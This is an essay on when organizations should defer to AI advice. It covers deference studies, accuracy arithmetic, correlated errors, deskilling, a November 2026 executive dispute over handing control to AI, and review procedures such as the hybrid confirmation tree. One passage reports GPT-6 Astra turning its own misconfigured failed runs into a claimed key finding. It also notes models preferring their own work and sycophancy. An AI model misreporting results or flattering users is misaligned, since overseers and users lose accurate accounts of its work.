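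Outside the courts, officials do not seem to defer automatically either. In three Dutch experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023) found no sign that people followed an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, participants were more willing to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern did not appear in the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, although researchers often cite it as evidence that officials use AI selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that a recent scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm had made the civil servants more careful. In a field study of two Norwegian police units, Gundhus, Skjevrak and Wathne (*Negotiating Digital Traces*, 2025) found that officers did not necessarily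 use recorded data as intended under the official intelligence doctrine, sometimes with adverse results.

Selective use can do harm even if its average effect is small. Officials who adopt an AI's reading only when it agrees with them will change few decisions, but they may become more confident in the ones they were already going to make. If the chatbot is sycophantic, most of its readings would already agree with them.

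### What separates the two kinds of organization

No study has varied the conditions that might lead similar organizations to defer, so the best available evidence is a comparison of cases that differ in many ways. Still, some of the differences between the judges and the safety group in Birmingham seem to matter.

For a judge, a risk score is one item among many, because she also reads the case file, hears the lawyers and sees the defendant. The safety group, by contrast, depended on the police for most of what it knew. Its members could hardly have checked a claim about a match in London, let alone the claims about disorder in Amsterdam.

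The judge also knows that she is looking at a score, so she can set it aside and decide the case without it. Copilot's claim was one sentence among many in a report, and nobody could set it aside without first knowing it was there.

Judges and radiologists also face different consequences for disagreeing. American judges generally can't be sued for their rulings, and overriding a score is a normal part of their job. A radiologist can be sued, and the mock jurors' responses suggest that overruling the AI would count against her. In Birmingham the pressure came from rank. Cooke says that unusually many police officers, of unusually high rank, attended the group's meetings, and that the force argued so emphatically that members had little choice but to accept its view.

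Finally, a judge reads the score and decides what it means for the case, much like the bankers who interpreted their own analyses. The West Midlands report, by contrast, passed from a search to a writer to a committee, and no one at any stage had all the information.

The kind of AI could also explain some of this. Most risk scores come from fairly simple statistical formulas that weigh a few facts, such as age and criminal history, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi excluded tools that summarize documents or draft text. A judge who disregards a score might take seriously a fluent explanation of why the defendant is dangerous, which is closer to what the buyer gets from her chatbot.

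These conditions can also vary within one company. The buyer talks to the foundry every week, knows which parts of her report came from the chatbot, and may treat its interpretation as one opinion among several. The chief executive gets only a one-line summary that the foundry is in distress, with no other evidence and no reason to think the judgment came from anyone but purchasing.

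## What an organization gains and loses by deferring

A pump company's chief executive who acts on the purchasing department's one-line summary may be deferring to a chatbot without knowing it. If the chatbot interprets suppliers' behavior better than the company's buyer does, the company could still make better decisions when she passes on its answers unchanged than when she corrects them.

### When corrections make results worse

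Suppose an AI gives the right answer with probability a, and a reviewer can overrule it. She fixes a share f of its wrong answers and breaks a share b of its right ones. The accuracy of the two together is:

accuracy = a + (1 − a)f − ab

Her review helps only if f/b is greater than a/(1 − a). When the AI is right 70% of the time, she has to be more than 2.3 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one. At 90% she has to be more than nine times as likely, and at 99% more than 99 times. So if a software update makes the AI more accurate, her review can start to do more harm than good even though she is as good at her job as before.

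*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two experiments that had the same design and opposite results. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time, and people saw its answer before making the final decision. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Since the AI got 27 of every 100 bird pictures wrong, people must have corrected at least 17 of those answers.

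The people judging hotel reviews could have done much better with the information they had. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, then the person, the AI or both were right about 88% of the time, but people often couldn't tell which was right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

A meta-analysis of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI, found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but did 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

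Newer AI has not reversed this pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search the literature on generative AI and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. With a gap of 0.35, a random performance by the better party alone would beat one by the combination about 60% of the time.

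The second figure comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, and it shrinks to 0.20 without outliers. The comparison is also slightly harsh, because when a person and an AI are about equally good, whichever scores higher in an experiment becomes the benchmark, and part of that lead is luck. One result did change from the earlier meta-analysis. Explanations made no detectable difference there, but in the new one people gained more from AI that explained its answers, though the studies may have differed in other ways too.

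Reviewing an AI's answers also takes time. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) points out that advice can improve an expert's judgment only by contradicting it, and that experts spend a lot of time reconciling contradictions. The paper proposes AI advisors that stay silent when the expected benefit doesn't justify that time. It also notes that a less accurate AI can be the better advisor if it is strong where the expert is weak. This advantage disappears if the expert defers, because she then gets the AI's weaknesses as well.

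An organization that keeps a less accurate reviewer may be paying to make its decisions worse. Human reviewers can also judge badly, as some of the judges who overrode risk scores did. This argument for deference is strong when the organization knows that the AI is more accurate. The pump company could find that out for delivery forecasts, but it has no scored record of the chatbot's explanations. It could still reason that an AI that outperforms the buyer on everything the company can check is probably better on the rest, but that inference depends on skill at checkable questions carrying over to judgment.

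### Recent models on real research work

Epoch AI has tested this on its own staff's work, and the results suggest that the skill carries over imperfectly. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the standards Epoch sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work and tasks involving judgment.

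Epoch tested six newer models in November. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, all of them fell short of the employee standard on every task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A company that chose its AI advisor by benchmark scores would have missed this difference.

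In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. In an example from October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. The data were accurate, but GPT-6 Astra had misjudged what they meant. A chatbot that receives only half of the foundry's emails could similarly conclude that the foundry has stopped communicating.

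These are one organization's tasks and standards, and a human employee's first draft can also need revision. The gap may not last. If the two rounds are comparable, the best average rose 17 points in about a month. Epoch had already removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

The errors that remain may also be harder for a reviewer to catch. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the weaknesses of the newest models are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. If so, the share of wrong answers a reviewer fixes could fall even as the AI improves. That strengthens the case for leaving good answers alone, but makes it harder for an organization to tell whether the answers are good. Asking the AI to judge its own answers is not reliable,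 because the models in Epoch's November test preferred their own output to better human work.

### When everyone consults the same model

An accurate AI can still leave a group worse off if everyone in it makes the same mistakes. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity. Each person's errors have a spread of s, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. The errors added together have a variance (squared spread) of ns² + n(n − 1)rs². Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the average:

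variance = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

If five people's judgments each have a spread of 20, their average has a spread of 8.9 when their errors are unrelated and 16.5 when the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.6. At that correlation, averaging five people reduces the spread only as much as averaging about one and a half independent people would, and averaging an unlimited number would still leave a spread of 15.5.

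This comparison holds each person's accuracy fixed, which is unfair to an AI that makes everyone more accurate. To include that benefit, take five buyers whose own errors are unrelated and have a spread of 20, and an AI whose errors have a spread of 10. The buyers all see the AI's estimate and give it the same weight, and the company averages their final answers:

| Weight on the AI | Spread of one buyer's errors | Correlation between buyers | Spread of the average |
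|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 8.9 |
| 0.39 | 12.8 | 0.09 | 6.7 |
| 0.80 | 8.9 | 0.80 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 1 | 10.0 |

The best weight for a single buyer to give the AI is 0.80, as calculated earlier. For the group it is about 0.44, because the average of five independent buyers is slightly more accurate than the AI. Each buyer who gives the AI the weight best for her own answer therefore makes the company's answer worse. The average weight of 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found looks like egocentric discounting in a single buyer, but it would be close to the best weight for this group.

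The result depends heavily on the buyers' errors being independent. If those errors had a correlation above about 0.06, which is likely among colleagues who read the same emails, the AI alone would be more accurate than the average of the buyers' unaided answers. Many companies also have only one buyer on a question, so they have no group average to lose.

Shared errors also matter when people are making different decisions. Suppose an AI misjudges a late supplier 20% of the time, and ten buyers each ask it about a different supplier. If its errors are unrelated, it will get about two suppliers wrong, and the chance that it gets all ten wrong is about one in ten million. But suppose the errors all come from one habit, such as treating slow replies as a sign of insolvency, and all ten suppliers reply slowly. The company may then misjudge all ten and pay healthy suppliers in advance, even if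 the AI's average accuracy is still 80%.

Using a second model from another developer may not solve the problem. For their 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues had a Claude model check samples of GPT models' work. Claude agreed with 90% of the decisions on which abstracts to keep, but the researchers warn that models from different families may still make similar errors.

### Losing the practice that judgment needs

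People learn to interpret situations partly by doing it, and AI is taking over some of the work that gives them practice. In a survey by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five workers said that AI now did most or all of at least one task they or their team had previously given to a coworker or contractor. The most common tasks were analyzing data (7.1% of respondents) and reading work documents (5.7%). A junior buyer learns to recognize a struggling supplier by doing this kind of work. However, the survey doesn't show that anyone has lost a skill.

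In the *Academy of Management Review*, Dirk Lindebaum of the University of Bath and three co-authors have proposed a theory of how using AI might weaken "managerial phronesis", the practical wisdom that managers develop through experience, reflection and dealing with people. According to the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026), they expect "epistemic de-skilling", a gradual loss of knowledge-related abilities, when managers under intense time pressure use AI as a shortcut. Such managers may stop asking important questions or seeking other perspectives.

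The model also includes "epistemic up-skilling", in which managers use AI to challenge their assumptions and test their reasoning. Lindebaum and colleagues expect this mostly where managers have to justify their decisions, because AI often struggles to explain its answers and an accountable manager has to supply the missing reasons herself.

Both halves of this argument are theory, and the second seems weaker. If gaps in AI's explanations make managers think, a chatbot that gives a fluent reason for everything gives them less cause to, whether or not its reasons are sound. Accountability may make managers think harder if they must explain their reasoning, but less if they only have to avoid blame. The mock jurors' verdicts in the radiology experiments, for example, give doctors a reason to go along with the AI.

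Evidence from medicine concerns a different skill, finding polyps during colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers before and after the centers began using AI to help find polyps in some patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, and each period was only three months long.

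The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. Spotting a polyp is a perceptual task, and a buyer's knowledge of how suppliers behave might fade at a different rate. A hospital can notice a decline by counting adenomas, but the pump company has no similar measure for its buyers' explanations, so their judgment could deteriorate for years before anyone noticed.

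An organization could accept the loss of skill, as engineers did with slide rules. That is reasonable if the AI is always available and remains better than people, but someone still has to judge whether it remains better. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people improved on the AI mainly where they were better than it to begin with. A buyer who loses practice may become worse than the AI, so that her corrections do harm. Deference would then look right by the company's own figures, partly because it had made her worse. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates don't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention, so the experiments can't show how large this effect is.

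### Whose interests count

Some readings remain in dispute even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose the buyer, the finance director and the chatbot all put the chance that the foundry is failing at 40%. Should the company treat it as a failing supplier and move half its orders elsewhere? Let H be the harm if it does so and the foundry is healthy, and M the harm if it does nothing and the foundry fails. With p as the chance of failure, moving the orders does less expected harm when pM is greater than (1 − p)H, which means:

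p > H/(H + M)

If the buyer counts only her own company's losses, she might set H at $20,000 for an unnecessary second source and M at $180,000 for a stopped production line. The threshold is then 10%, so at the estimated 40% she should move the orders. But losing those orders could cost a healthy foundry and its workers $250,000. If she counts that as well, H rises to $270,000, the threshold becomes 60%, and she should wait. A more accurate AI could improve the 40% estimate, and perhaps the dollar figures, but greater accuracy can't settle whether the foundry's losses should count.

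In practice nobody writes these sums down. "The supplier is in distress" contains an unstated choice about whose losses matter, though it reads as a description. If the description comes from a chatbot, that choice may have come from the model's training. As earlier sections noted, models differ on whether shareholders come first, and they often criticize a user's view without presenting their own as a view.

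The company could state its values in the prompt and ask the AI to apply them. This would help with interests the company can name in advance, but interpreting a situation includes noticing who has a stake in it, and a buyer may not think of the foundry's workers until she talks to one. The buyer is not necessarily fairer than the AI, since she may prefer the interpretation that protects her bonus, and the AI might mention the workers when she would not. The argument for leaving the decision with her is that her job makes her responsible for it. Her superiors can ask why she ignored the foundry's losses and can overrule or replace her, and the foundry can complain to them about her by name.

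This argument holds only if she made the choice herself. If she signs whatever the chatbot writes, the company can blame her, but nobody has weighed the interests.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued over a much larger version of this question. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 25, describes a common view inside Anthropic. According to Mills's sources, who are familiar with internal discussions, some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mills attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others the argument that once AI demonstrably prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person, refusing to hand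 over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers.

Amodei had told *The New York Times* in February that people will want to give AI the decisions that lives and safety depend on, though society will need time to adapt. He also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

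Executives at rival companies had spoken up for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to become more efficient or secure. He opposes letting AI govern, but distinguishes this from letting it carry out tasks. *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (Ya Libnan, 2026) gives driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing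 software as his examples of such tasks. He thinks giving AI more freedom in these areas is clearly desirable in many cases and will save lives. He also said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses to limit job losses, or to restrict AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him. But Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, according to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

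On the record, the executives disagree less than the exchange suggests. All of them reject handing society over to AI, and neither Wang nor Altman objects to AI driving cars in the statements they gave. Mills attributes the stronger view, that refusing to hand over control would be unethical, to Amodei and others, but does not quote them saying it. The companies also have a commercial interest in how they sound, and Mills reports that some AI leaders privately fear that talk of turning over decisions is feeding a public backlash.

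The comparison with self-driving cars is the most convincing version of the accuracy argument. People broadly agree that crashes are bad, and anyone can count them. But in the foundry's case, nobody tracks whether explanations turn out to be right, and people may disagree about which outcome is worse. Amodei's distinction between tasks and governing is also hard to apply. To the pump company, explaining why a supplier is late is a task, but the foundry's workers live with the consequences and have no say in it. Altman's and Wang's statements are too general to help, since a buyer can have agency over the future and still want a second opinion on three missed deliveries.

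### Where each argument applies

The accuracy case is strong for some of the pump company's questions and irrelevant to others:

| Judgment | Case for deferring on accuracy | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| How late will the next shipment be? | Strong, once the AI has a better scored record than the buyer | One fault in the AI could affect forecasts for every supplier |
| Which of two foundries should get the order? | Strong for predicting delays and defects, if the AI's record is better | Someone has to decide how much price should count against quality |
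| Why were three deliveries late? | Plausible but unproven, because few explanations ever get a score | The buyer may know things the AI doesn't, and loses practice if she stops asking |
| Should the company protect itself at the foundry's expense? | None beyond the facts it depends on | The answer depends on whose interests count |

The third row is the hardest to settle. A company with an inexperienced buyer and no time may well do better adopting the AI's explanation, and this will probably be true of more companies as models improve. The case for the buyer using her own judgment is stronger when she has visited the foundry, when several colleagues would otherwise form separate views, or when decisions based on a wrong explanation would be expensive to reverse.

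A single chatbot reply can combine a prediction, an explanation and a recommendation. For example, it might tell a buyer that the next shipment will be nine days late because the foundry is failing, and that she should move her orders now. She could reasonably accept the nine-day estimate, investigate the explanation, and take the decision about the orders to someone accountable for it.

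## Procedures that keep human judgment independent

Once the buyer at the pump company has read the chatbot's explanation of the late castings, she can't easily investigate the delay as if she hadn't. Her judgment is independent if she forms it before, or without, seeing the AI's answer. Several procedures are meant to protect independent judgment by changing the order in which people and AI judge, or by hiding the AI's answer from some of the people involved. Most tests of these procedures used questions with known answers, and the benefits were often smaller than one might hope.

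### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In many public agencies, officials see an AI's assessment before making their own. In Catalonia, for example, an official confirms or changes the rating from RisCanvi, a system that estimates how likely prisoners are to reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites reports that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. An obvious remedy is for officials to write down their own judgment before they see the rating. This is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust it too little.

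Agudo and colleagues tested whether it helps to judge a case before seeing an AI's rating. In their study, 150 people from Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI gave the right rating in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. One group rated each defendant before seeing the AI's rating, and the other rated them afterwards. In the third case, 66.2% of the people who rated before seeing the AI's answer were right, compared with 36.8% of those who rated after seeing it.

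Most of this advantage disappeared when the people who had judged first saw the AI's rating and could confirm or change it. Only 43.2% of them ended with the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the group that confirmed or changed the AI's rating without judging first, and the difference could be due to chance. People also did worse without the AI when it was right. Among those who had not yet seen its ratings, 35.1% got both of the first two cases right, compared with 63.2% of those who had.

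The wrong rating led more people to hesitate than to adopt it. Of the 74 who judged first, only 10 ended with the AI's answer, and the counts imply that 32 settled on "medium". Most of the witness statements clearly pointed one way, which weakens the case for moving toward the middle, though doing so can be reasonable when a credible advisor disagrees.

A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers and nine cases, had a similar outcome. When the statements suggested innocence and the AI suggested guilt, people who had not seen the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who had seen it. But when people confirmed or changed the AI's ratings, 31.3% of those who had judged first were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5% of those who had not.

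The buyer's first answer can become a formality. She knows the chatbot's answer is coming, and nothing obliges her to defend her own later, so she may type "bargaining tactic" without opening the emails. If the finance director questions her only when she disagrees with the AI, it is also safer for her to change her answer to match the AI's.

The company could ask her to explain her first answer and, if she changes it, to explain why. This would take a few minutes per case. The experiments don't show whether it would help, but it would at least record how often the chatbot changes her mind. Agudo and colleagues suggest a larger change, in which a person judges first, the AI gives a second opinion, and another person or a committee settles any disagreement.

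### Separate judgments with a tie-breaker

The hybrid confirmation tree follows this pattern, but the first person never sees the AI's answer:

1. A person and an AI each judge the case alone.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that answer is final.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's answer and then decides. The comparison used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrests. The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall.

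The tree's advantage came from cases in which the AI contradicted someone and was right. Tie-breakers reached the AI's answer in 71% of these cases, while people who saw the answer adopted it in only 34%. The tree did worse when the AI contradicted someone and was wrong. Tie-breakers went against the AI in only 47% of those cases, while people who saw its answer rejected it in 80%. The gain outweighed the loss because the AI was right 77% of the time overall.

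In these datasets, then, the tree mainly corrected people's habit of giving advice too little weight. An organization whose staff give it too much weight can't expect the same benefit. If they already copy every answer the AI gives, they are exactly as accurate as the AI, and the tree might make them less accurate. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that the tree was less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets they examined.

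A worked case shows where the gains and losses come from. Let h be the chance that a person is right and a the chance that the AI is right, and suppose that their errors are unrelated. The tree's accuracy is:

accuracy = ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and they judge 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The first person and the AI are both right in 560 cases and both wrong in 60, and all 620 answers stand. They disagree in the other 380, and the second person gets 70% of those right, or 266, which brings the total to 826 right answers.

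| Procedure | Right answers in 1,000 cases | People needed per case |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 700 | 1 |
| One person who sees the AI's answer | 754 | 1 |
| Majority of three people | 784 | 2.42 |
| AI alone | 800 | 0 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 826 | 1.38 |

The second row rests on the assumption that people adopt right and wrong advice as often as they did in the ten datasets. The majority vote needs fewer than three people on average because the third person judges only when the first two disagree.

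The result depends heavily on the errors being unrelated. Suppose the first person is also wrong in 150 of the AI's 200 wrong cases, perhaps because both read the same misleading emails. They then agree on 150 wrong answers, which nobody reviews, and disagree in only 200 cases. If the second person still gets 70% of those right, the tree's total falls to 790, slightly below the AI's own total.

The tree also does badly when people can barely do the task, because a tie-breaker who is nearly guessing adds little. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people working alone were right 51% of the time and the AI was right 87%. In three comparisons on this task, the tree did worse than showing people the AI's answer with supporting information, by up to 6 points.

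The main drawback is the extra labor, because the procedure needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases across the ten datasets. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the best people to be tie-breakers. When a weak first judge had a strong tie-breaker, the pair was 17 points more accurate than the weak judge with AI advice. A strong judge with a weak tie-breaker was about 3 points less accurate than the strong judge with AI advice.

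Berger and colleagues calculated what the tree would have produced by combining answers that people had given separately; nobody in these datasets used it. A tie-breaker at a real company would know that someone had disagreed with the AI, and might easily find out who. If the operations manager learns that the chatbot's answer is "cash problem" and a junior buyer's is "bluffing", the third judgment is no longer independent, and the calculation doesn't apply.

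### Dividing the work

People and AI can also do different parts of a job, so that nobody has to choose between two answers to the same question. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from a radiological society, describes a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the physician Eric Topol. Rajpurkar argues that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". He and Topol propose three arrangements:

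- **AI first.** The AI prepares the material, for example by summarizing a patient's records, and the radiologist interprets it.
- **Doctor first.** The radiologist interprets the scan, and the AI then drafts the report and recommends follow-up.
- **Case allocation.** The AI handles some cases entirely, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

The doctor-first arrangement protects independence best because the radiologist interprets the case before the AI contributes anything. Under the AI-first arrangement, the pump company's chatbot might turn forty emails into a timeline for the buyer to interpret. No one would tell her what to conclude, but if the timeline left out the furnace inspection, she probably wouldn't conclude that a furnace had broken. Case allocation deliberately removes human judgment from some cases, so it requires a reliable way to tell which cases are clear,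 but for late deliveries, deciding that a case is routine is already an interpretation.

A hospital could use different arrangements at different times. Rajpurkar and Topol suggest that a trauma center could let AI go first on chest X-rays overnight and put the doctor first when teaching residents. This might also slow the loss of skill, because trainees would keep practicing interpretation. But Rajpurkar and Topol proposed this in an editorial without testing it, and they call for pilot programs that measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes. The cost is also hard to estimate, because the hospital would have to reorganize a department's work.

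### Making people think before they accept an answer

Other procedures let one person see the AI's answer and make the decision, but try to make that person think harder about the answer. In medicine, a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis can serve as a "cognitive forcing function", a step that interrupts a quick judgment. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied this idea to AI advice. The study's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. Some saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion.

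The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. For those meals, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people who used the forcing designs. People without any AI answered correctly 49% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion immediately and 27% for those who used the forcing designs. The forcing designs therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

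Across all meals, people picked the ingredient about as accurately with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Forcing probably helped them resist wrong suggestions, but they lost about as much by following fewer right ones. None of the three forcing designs was clearly better than the others. People found them more complex, and tended to like and trust a design less when it helped them resist wrong suggestions. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited the most, so a company might see the strongest effects in the employees who need the procedure least.

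Buçinca and Gajos later worked on a system that adjusts how much help each person gets. According to Harvard's engineering school, the 2026 version can show a full recommendation, give a partial explanation or withhold the answer, depending on how skilled the person is, how much they enjoy thinking and how confident the AI is. In experiments with 316 and 964 people, participants chose exercises for fictitious patients. They made better decisions with the version designed for accuracy than with support that always gave the answer.

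Improving people's own skills was harder. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2024 manuscript by Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, describes experiments of the same sizes. The version designed for learning beat the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. These people also seldom asked for help when it was optional. Others may ask too often. In a three-month study described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When does AI assistance undermine learning*, chess students who could consult an AI tutor at any time improved by 30%, compared with 64% for students who got help only when the system provided it. So letting people decide when to see the AI's answer is not a dependable safeguard.

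The adaptive system would be difficult to use for interpretive judgments because it learned when to help from 142 people's right and wrong answers. The pump company has no record of which of its explanations for late deliveries were right or wrong, but it could still use a waiting period or a required first answer.

An AI could also respond to a person's reasoning without recommending anything. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a system for investment decisions in *AI help me think but for myself*. One advantage is that the buyer would have to reason before getting any help. But a sycophantic model could just repeat her own theory with better arguments.

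### Competing explanations and appointed dissenters

If the foundry is late because it has found a better-paying customer, and the buyer, the chatbot and the tie-breaker all miss this possibility, the hybrid confirmation tree will produce a wrong answer however independent they are. Asking the chatbot for several explanations is an easy way to reduce that risk. A list may not be enough, since the models that Yuan and colleagues tested often mentioned several explanations and then gave advice that assumed one. The buyer could also ask which facts count against each explanation before asking what to do.

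Intelligence agencies have a more formal version, the analysis of competing hypotheses. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, set it out in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis and every piece of evidence, then marks whether each piece fits each hypothesis. Evidence that fits all of them doesn't help the analyst choose. The best hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it. In the supplier's case, the missed dates and the sales director's silence fit all the explanations, so the buyer should set them aside. The foundry also paid the penalty without objecting, which is more useful evidence because it counts against both a cash shortage and a bargaining tactic.

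Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami found little support for the method in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018). Analysts who had just learned it were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no particular method. Adjusting the analysts' probabilities so that they added up properly, and then averaging them across people, cut the average error by 61%. The study used only one task, but its results suggest that combining separate judgments can help more than structuring one person's reasoning.

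Appointing a dissenter has a similar weakness. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that someone who really held a minority view stimulated more original thinking than someone playing devil's advocate. An AI told to disagree is always playing a role, but it may still help people who have doubts of their own. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an AI devil's advocate made one junior group member feel less alone. "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion", the member said. The effect on decisions was subtle, and another junior member thought the extra effort wasn't worthwhile if the outcome stayed the same.

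Two larger experiments tested whether an AI can improve a group's discussion when each member knows something the others don't. This is common in companies. At the pump company, the buyer may know about the silent sales director, while only finance knows that the foundry paid the penalty. The experiments reached different results:

| | Alsobay (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* | *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) |
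|---|---|---|
| Groups | 281 | 138 |
| Task | Choose a city for a sporting event | Choose the best job candidate |
| AI's role | Facilitate the discussion | Summarize, encourage quiet members, play devil's advocate |
| Effect on discussion | Groups shared more information | Groups exchanged more messages signaling agreement |
| Effect on decision | None detected, with a human or an AI facilitator | Groups agreeing on the right candidate rose from 32.6% to 56.5% |

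The newer result is encouraging, especially because the AI didn't know which candidate was right. But groups in that experiment received all three kinds of help together, so we can't tell whether the dissent mattered. The experiments also differed in task, group size and AI system, any of which could explain why only one found better decisions.

A second model can act as the critic. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. But each question had one right answer, and the debaters could quote the story as proof. There may be no such proof for the late castings, and two models that have read the same emails can easily miss the same explanation.

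### Applying the tree to the late castings

The hybrid confirmation tree has been compared with ordinary AI advice on more kinds of task than the other procedures here, so it is the most reasonable one for the pump company to adapt. The adaptation has to allow for more than two possible answers:

1. The buyer reads the emails and delivery records and writes down each explanation she considers possible, with a probability and her reasons. She leaves some probability for explanations she hasn't thought of.
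2. A colleague gives the chatbot the same documents without mentioning her theory, and asks for several explanations, a probability for each and the facts against it.
3. If the buyer and the chatbot favor the same explanation, the company accepts it for now.
4. If they don't, the operations manager reads the documents without seeing either answer and chooses an explanation.
5. If the manager's explanation matches neither of theirs, someone visits the foundry or calls its other customers before the company does anything expensive.

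The last step departs from the tree that Berger and colleagues tested, in which the second person always decides. They expect the tree might also work for open-ended problems but haven't tested it on any. Someone would also have to decide what counts as agreement, since "the foundry is short of cash" and "the owner is taking money out of the business" might be the same explanation or two different ones.

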